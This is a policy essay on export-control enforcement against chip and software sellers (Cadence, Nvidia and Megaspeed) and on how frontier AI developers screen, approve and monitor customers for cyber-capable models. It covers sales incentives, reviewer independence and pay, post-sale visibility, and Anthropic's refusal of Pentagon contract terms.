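Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty. If the allegations are true, asking these sellers who the final customer was would have been as useless as it was at Cadence. Paying the sellers differently might not have helped either, because a co-founder usually gains far more from shares than from commission.

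Other cases involve deception that could fool an honest seller. In May 2026 Taiwan began its first criminal case over AI chip smuggling, against three people accused of using forged documents to send servers to mainland China. The Next Web reported that one type of server with Nvidia AI chips sold in China for about $1 million, nearly double the US list price. A smuggler who bought at the list price could make almost $500,000 per server, enough to pay for convincing forgeries.

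Nvidia's position is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had complied with all US export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips. Other companies build the chips into computers and sell them on, and Huang blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

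Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled any to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House committees that Nvidia's review of Megaspeed as a new customer had found no red flags. According to the committee aide who questioned Teter, Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time, and an apparent shell company had taken ownership of it days earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) also reported that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed refused access to its sites in Malaysia. Nvidia did not tell the US government that it had stopped.

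NPR dates the block to June 2025, and Bot Mutiny dates it to October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date when Nvidia says it cut the company off. The chips may have come from other suppliers, since many companies sell computers that contain them. One seller's refusal has limited effect if other sellers do not know about it.

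Nobody has shown that Nvidia took part in smuggling. If Megaspeed did divert chips, Nvidia may have been deceived, but it had also approved a customer with no reported revenue and unclear ownership. There is some evidence that Nvidia's checks worked elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to Teter, Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking beyond the company placing the order to who would buy the servers.

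### What export law adds to a company's own rules

A company can overlook a breach of its own sales policy, but it can't protect itself under export law by not looking. Under that law, a company knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials may infer this awareness from its deliberate avoidance of the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this definition when it accused Cadence of ignoring circumstances that should have led to further checks. In practice, an exporter that sees a warning sign has to investigate it or risk a penalty.

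Exporters also have to keep records, which help investigators reconstruct what a company knew. One Cadence salesperson's 2017 expense report named the customer as Central South CAD Center and, twice, as the university.

After the two agencies credited each other's penalties, the total came to about $140.6 million, or 3.1 times the value of the exports. That multiple is close to the one in the Neurontin settlement and, like that one, is a weak deterrent if a company thinks the government is unlikely to catch it. People who break export law can face up to 20 years in prison, and the plea agreement leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals. But the account executive lived in China, where American prosecutors have little power.

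Companies can also receive credit for reporting themselves, but this gives little incentive to a company that expects to escape detection. Cadence received no such credit because it had not come forward in time, though cooperating and improving its compliance reduced its criminal fine by 20%, from $90.6 million to $72.5 million. It had about five months between discovering the customer's identity and receiving the subpoena, and the prospect of credit evidently did not persuade it to report.

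The record on detection is therefore mixed. The Entity List, the training and the threat of prison were all in place from 2015, yet the sales continued for five years. The law helped in two ways that did not depend on a salesperson speaking up. A rule change made Cadence's compliance staff look at customers again, using records the sales staff did not control, and the government later used its power to demand documents to uncover what the company had not reported.

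These cases do not show how often export checks succeed, since a smuggler who fails a check may try another seller. Cadence has hired more compliance staff and improved its screening of customers and databases, and prosecutors accepted that its programme was now effective. It must complete two audits for the bureau, with the first report due by March 2027. Its annual compliance reports to prosecutors will generally remain confidential, so outsiders may not learn whether the new checks have caught another customer like this one.

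## Who may buy a frontier model: customer screening and the power to refuse a sale

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems available, now screen some customers more closely than Cadence did. Their strictest checks concern hacking. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it, but it would help a thief just as much, so the developer has to judge the customer as well as the request. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a fair amount about how they judge customers, but much less about what happens when a salesperson wants one approved.

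### Identity checks and vetted access

The most basic check confirms only the customer's identity. IT Brew (2025) described an ID check that OpenAI introduced for organisations that connect their own software to its models. An analyst told the outlet that the check was simpler than Microsoft's and verified the organisation, not each user. A dishonest employee could therefore use a model under a verified employer's name.

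OpenAI requires extra checks before it relaxes its safeguards for security work. Its programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red also gives approved firms access to specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For firms, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business identity check by an outside company, Persona, followed by OpenAI's own checks of eligibility and suitability.

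Anthropic initially chose the customers itself. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the first members, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion does not depend on how much a customer would spend, although Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud.

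Other organisations can now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm what an organisation does, whether someone could pass on the model's abilities to others, and whether a government could force the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for the highest tier.

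According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Reviewers who approve the wrong customer for Mythos are in effect removing those safeguards for that customer.

Both companies also restrict resale. OpenAI's approved customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to do security work for clients, but a company officer must sign off on the service and the clients may not use the model themselves. These rules address the problem Nvidia described, in which the buyer is several sales removed from the seller. But they still depend on the approved firm following them or the developer noticing when it doesn't.

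Governments can override a developer's choice of customers. In 2026 the US government used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval.

### Where salespeople come in

| Check | Who decides | Main information | Salesperson's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Application and identity check | Firms can apply directly |
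| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Business identity check and internal checks | Takes the customer's first inquiry |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Importance and security of the customer's software | None published |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government at the highest tier | Application, identity check and attested security controls | Once the first contact for some customers |
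| Country and reseller limits | Anthropic's safeguards staff | Evidence of identity and the customer's declarations | None published |
| Exemption from data retention | OpenAI | The customer's eligibility and needs | Customer asks the sales team |

OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. This rule is useful because it stops a salesperson from selling approval as part of a deal. But a firm that wants Daybreak Red has to start with its account representative, and a firm that thinks OpenAI has misjudged its eligibility is supposed to ask the account team. The salesperson can therefore help frame the request and hears about any difficulty early. OpenAI does not identify the team that makes the final decision.

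Anthropic appears to have moved sales staff further from the application process. An earlier version of the programme's rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, told customers with sales-managed accounts to contact their sales representative to get started. An application form, *Cyber Use Case*, also referred customers without data retention to their representative. By October 2026 applicants were using an online portal. According to an email from the safeguards team at Anthropic (2026), an approved customer that is wrongly blocked can fill in a form, and the team reviews the specific block.

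Customers can appeal better through a form than through a salesperson, because the reviewers get the customer's own account in writing. A salesperson can still call the reviewers, though, and neither company appears to have said whether it allows this or whether a sales executive can overrule a refusal.

Exceptions can also add up. Anthropic normally requires customers in its cyber programme to let it keep their data to look for misuse. But customers already exempt from this requirement for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption until Anthropic introduces monitoring that works on data stored in the customer's own systems. These customers face fewer blocks on their use of the models, and Anthropic has less evidence of how they used them. Each exception may be reasonable, but someone should have to approve the combination.

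### When sellers shade the description

The reviewers' skill matters less than whether the deal descriptions they read are truthful. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 deals a developer considers in a year are unsuitable. If the reviewers get truthful descriptions, they catch 90% of them, so two get through.

Now suppose that salespeople write misleading descriptions of half of those 20 deals. One of them might write "security testing" and leave out that the customer plans to test other companies' systems without permission. The reviewers catch only 20% of the misleadingly described deals, so they miss eight of those ten. They also miss one of the ten described truthfully, so nine deals get through in total.

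The developer could respond in several ways:

| Change | Unsuitable deals that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| No change | 9 |
| Reviewers catch 99% of truthfully described unsuitable deals | 8.1 |
| Salespeople shade five descriptions instead of ten | 5.5 |
| Reviewers use their own information and catch 60% of shaded deals | 5 |
| Less shading and better information together | 3.5 |

Training reviewers to judge honestly described deals almost perfectly barely helps. Changing salespeople's pay so that they have less reason to slant their descriptions helps much more, as does giving reviewers information from other sources. The exact results depend on the invented percentages, but the pattern holds whenever most of the missed deals had slanted descriptions.

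Reviewers also refuse some suitable deals. If they stop 3% of the 980 suitable deals, they refuse about 29, along with the 11 unsuitable deals they catch, so a sales manager would be right to complain that most refusals are mistakes. But if the company responded by reversing half of all refusals without asking for new facts, five or six more unsuitable deals would get through, for a total of 14 or 15 out of 20. An appeal should therefore have to include new information that the reviewers can check.

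### What the seller can see afterwards

Even an honest description of how a customer plans to use a model can go out of date, so a developer also needs to know what customers do after the sale. Microsoft's experience in Israel shows how difficult this can be. In August 2025 The Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinian civilians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the arrangement had operated in secret for years, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

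Microsoft had investigated its work for the Israeli military earlier that year, after a previous Guardian report (ArcaMax). In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

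A second review, which started from the more precise allegations of August, reached a different conclusion. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some of the ministry's cloud and AI services. He explained that privacy commitments had kept investigators from opening the ministry's files, so they had used Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. These included evidence that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands.

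A seller can therefore learn a good deal without reading a customer's data, because it knows what the customer buys, how much the customer uses and where. Some of the evidence from September was probably already in Microsoft's records in May, but such records are much easier to interpret once someone knows what to look for. Journalists prompted both reviews, not Microsoft's monitoring, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not reach.

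The local sales office may have been part of the problem. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported in May 2026 that headquarters had investigated the department that sold to the defence ministry. Headquarters was concerned that the Israeli managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The general manager, known as a prominent salesman to the government sector, left the company, as did several managers in the office's governance department. Microsoft declined to comment.

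If Globes is right, headquarters, like Cadence's, depended on people who had a reason to protect the account. The Globes report does not explain why the governance managers left, so they may have done nothing wrong. No public evidence shows that commission played any part.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists five changes. Microsoft is strengthening its review of national security deals before it signs them and has given employees a way to report misuse anonymously. It is also reconsidering how it handles foreign security clearances, which could matter a great deal because an employee with a clearance may know exactly what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters. The list includes no change to how Microsoft pays its salespeople.

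A developer may see even less of how its model is used when another company builds it into a military system. The US military used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, in the 2026 war with Iran, and Claude reportedly ran in it at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school, according to The Next Web. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

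Amodei's uncertainty is not evidence that Claude contributed to the strike. But a developer that can't find out how a customer used its model can't confirm that a human really considered each decision. The contract and the checks before the sale are then almost all the protection it has. A developer that sells to a military could negotiate a right to some information after serious incidents, even if it can't see daily use of the model.

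### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, described at the start, is the clearest public case of an AI developer refusing a very large customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

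Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

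A salesperson or an analyst on the safeguards team could not have made this decision. The customer took its demand directly to the chief executive, as a customer of that size usually can. Screening by junior staff will seldom settle such a case, because the customer can appeal to senior executives. The outcome then depends on whether those executives are willing to lose the revenue.

In this case they were, although the contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The government's response put more than that at risk, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. A customer that brought in a fifth of the company's revenue would be harder to refuse.

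Whether a company refuses a sale also depends on who controls it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that a special class of shares leaves the founders largely in charge indefinitely. With the employees' support, they could overrule the trust that can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders are much harder to dismiss than a hired sales executive, so they can refuse a customer with less risk to their jobs. But they also hold shares, and outsiders can't count on them to refuse again.

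The appeals court's reasoning could discourage other developers from keeping control over their models after a sale. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). For safety, a developer should be able to restrict or withdraw a model when a customer misuses it, but this customer saw that ability as a security risk.

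Other large customers may draw the same conclusion and insist on contracts that limit the developer's power to cut them off. Globes reported that Amazon and Google are believed to have given the Israeli government such protections. The law is also unsettled. In August, a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), though that case concerned a different legal power.

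### Reviewers who can say no

Most deals are much smaller, and for those a well-designed sales gate can work. Its reviewers need information that has not passed through the salesperson. They could speak to the engineers who will run the system, look up who owns the customer, and compare the planned volume with the stated use. If a clinic with 20 doctors orders enough capacity for 20,000, it has either been badly advised or is buying for someone else. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires accurate answers, but a dishonest applicant will claim to have given them. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

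Reviewers also need a veto, so that the customer gets nothing until they approve. If they can only advise, a salesperson close to the end of a quarter has a strong incentive to complete the sale and deal with their objections afterward. Reviewers should not report to anyone with a sales target. At Wells Fargo, the risk officer for the branches reported to the executive whose sales plan had caused the problem. An AI developer could have its reviewers report to the head of safety and give them direct access to a committee of the board. The chief executive will probably keep the power to overrule them, but should have to do so in writing and tell the committee.

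Reviewers should not receive bonuses that depend on revenue, the number of deals approved or the speed of approval. Their shares in the company are a harder problem. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that staff who judge whether new models are safe have an extreme conflict of interest, because AI companies pay them largely in shares that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. The essay does not discuss customer screening, but customer reviewers have a similar conflict.

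A reviewer's shares in the developer are unlikely to corrupt her review of one ordinary customer, but they could affect her decisions about the rules themselves. Suppose she holds $2 million of shares in a developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue, and the share price moves in proportion to revenue. Refusing a $3 million deal would cost her about $100, which she could easily ignore. Enforcing a rule that drove away 5% of revenue would cost her $100,000. That percentage is realistic, since Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue.

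In the comments below the essay, a reader who also favours cash pay objected that an alarm is more convincing if raising it costs the person a lot of money. The reply was that a company should act on the size of the risk, whatever the warning cost. Some readers also objected to the expense. One estimated that replacing the shares of 1,000 well-paid technical staff would take about $600 million in cash a year. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of employees are reviewers. At the same rate, 50 reviewers would need $30 million a year, and the company would keep the shares.

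Paying reviewers in cash instead of shares does not make them indifferent, since they may still want their employer to succeed and their colleagues to like them. The company would also have to decide who counts as a reviewer, and people might avoid the job if it meant giving up shares that could rise tenfold.

After deployment, reviewers should compare how a customer uses the model with how it said it would use it. They could start with the largest increases in use, the customers with the loosest safeguards and any sale that took a salesperson past her quota. They also need the power to act on what they find. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access under its cyber programme. Narrowing access is often better than withdrawing it, because suddenly cutting off a hospital that relies on a system could harm patients. Reviewers may also be more willing to narrow access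 than to end a contract.

Sales pay is not a common subject of developers' published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research group that proposed such policies in 2023, compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It identifies nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model and conditions for halting its deployment, but pay is not one of them. All 12 policies provide for some accountability, such as oversight by the board or outsiders, and a rule on pay would fit there.

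The omission is understandable, because developers wrote these policies mainly to decide whether a model is safe to release. An unsuitable sale usually involves a model that has already passed that test and a customer or use that should have been refused. California's Senate Bill 53 could give a promise about pay legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a developer stated in its framework that nobody who approves customers earns more when sales rise, breaking that promise could arguably violate the law.

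### The case against screening

The most common complaint about checks like these is delay. Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within two business days under its earlier rules, and within seven after it expanded the programme. A week hardly matters to a company negotiating a yearly contract, but it does to a hospital trying to get an intruder out of its network. A developer can limit this delay by checking only the riskier uses. Anthropic, for example, lets all customers use its general models to review their own code and fix known flaws. It could also give urgent applicants limited access under close monitoring while it completes the review.

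Refusals can also be arbitrary. Anthropic has acknowledged that it expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Its criteria, such as the legal environment where an organisation works, leave reviewers a lot of discretion, and an honest firm in an unfavourable country may be unable to do anything about being refused. At both developers, independent researchers have less access than companies, although they find many important flaws. Written reasons and a deadline for appeals would help. If developers published how many applicants they refused and how many refusals they reversed, outsiders could tell whether they were being too strict.

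Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank identifies its customers, learns what is normal for them to spot unusual activity, and looks more closely at riskier ones. The comparison is good, but such rules deal mainly with customers who lie. They are less effective if an employee helps a customer give the right answers, as Insys's staff did when they told insurers what the insurers needed to hear. A developer therefore needs to consider how it pays its salespeople when it designs its customer checks.

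The strongest argument against screening is that a refused customer can go elsewhere. According to Guardian reporting reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft cut it off, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happens, a developer that refuses sales could lose business without making anyone safer.

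This argument is weaker while only a few companies sell the most capable models, because a refused customer then has to use a worse model or wait. Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the first weeks of the programme, and that finding flaws had become easier than verifying and repairing them. Each month that attackers lack a comparable model gives the owners of that software time to fix some of those flaws.
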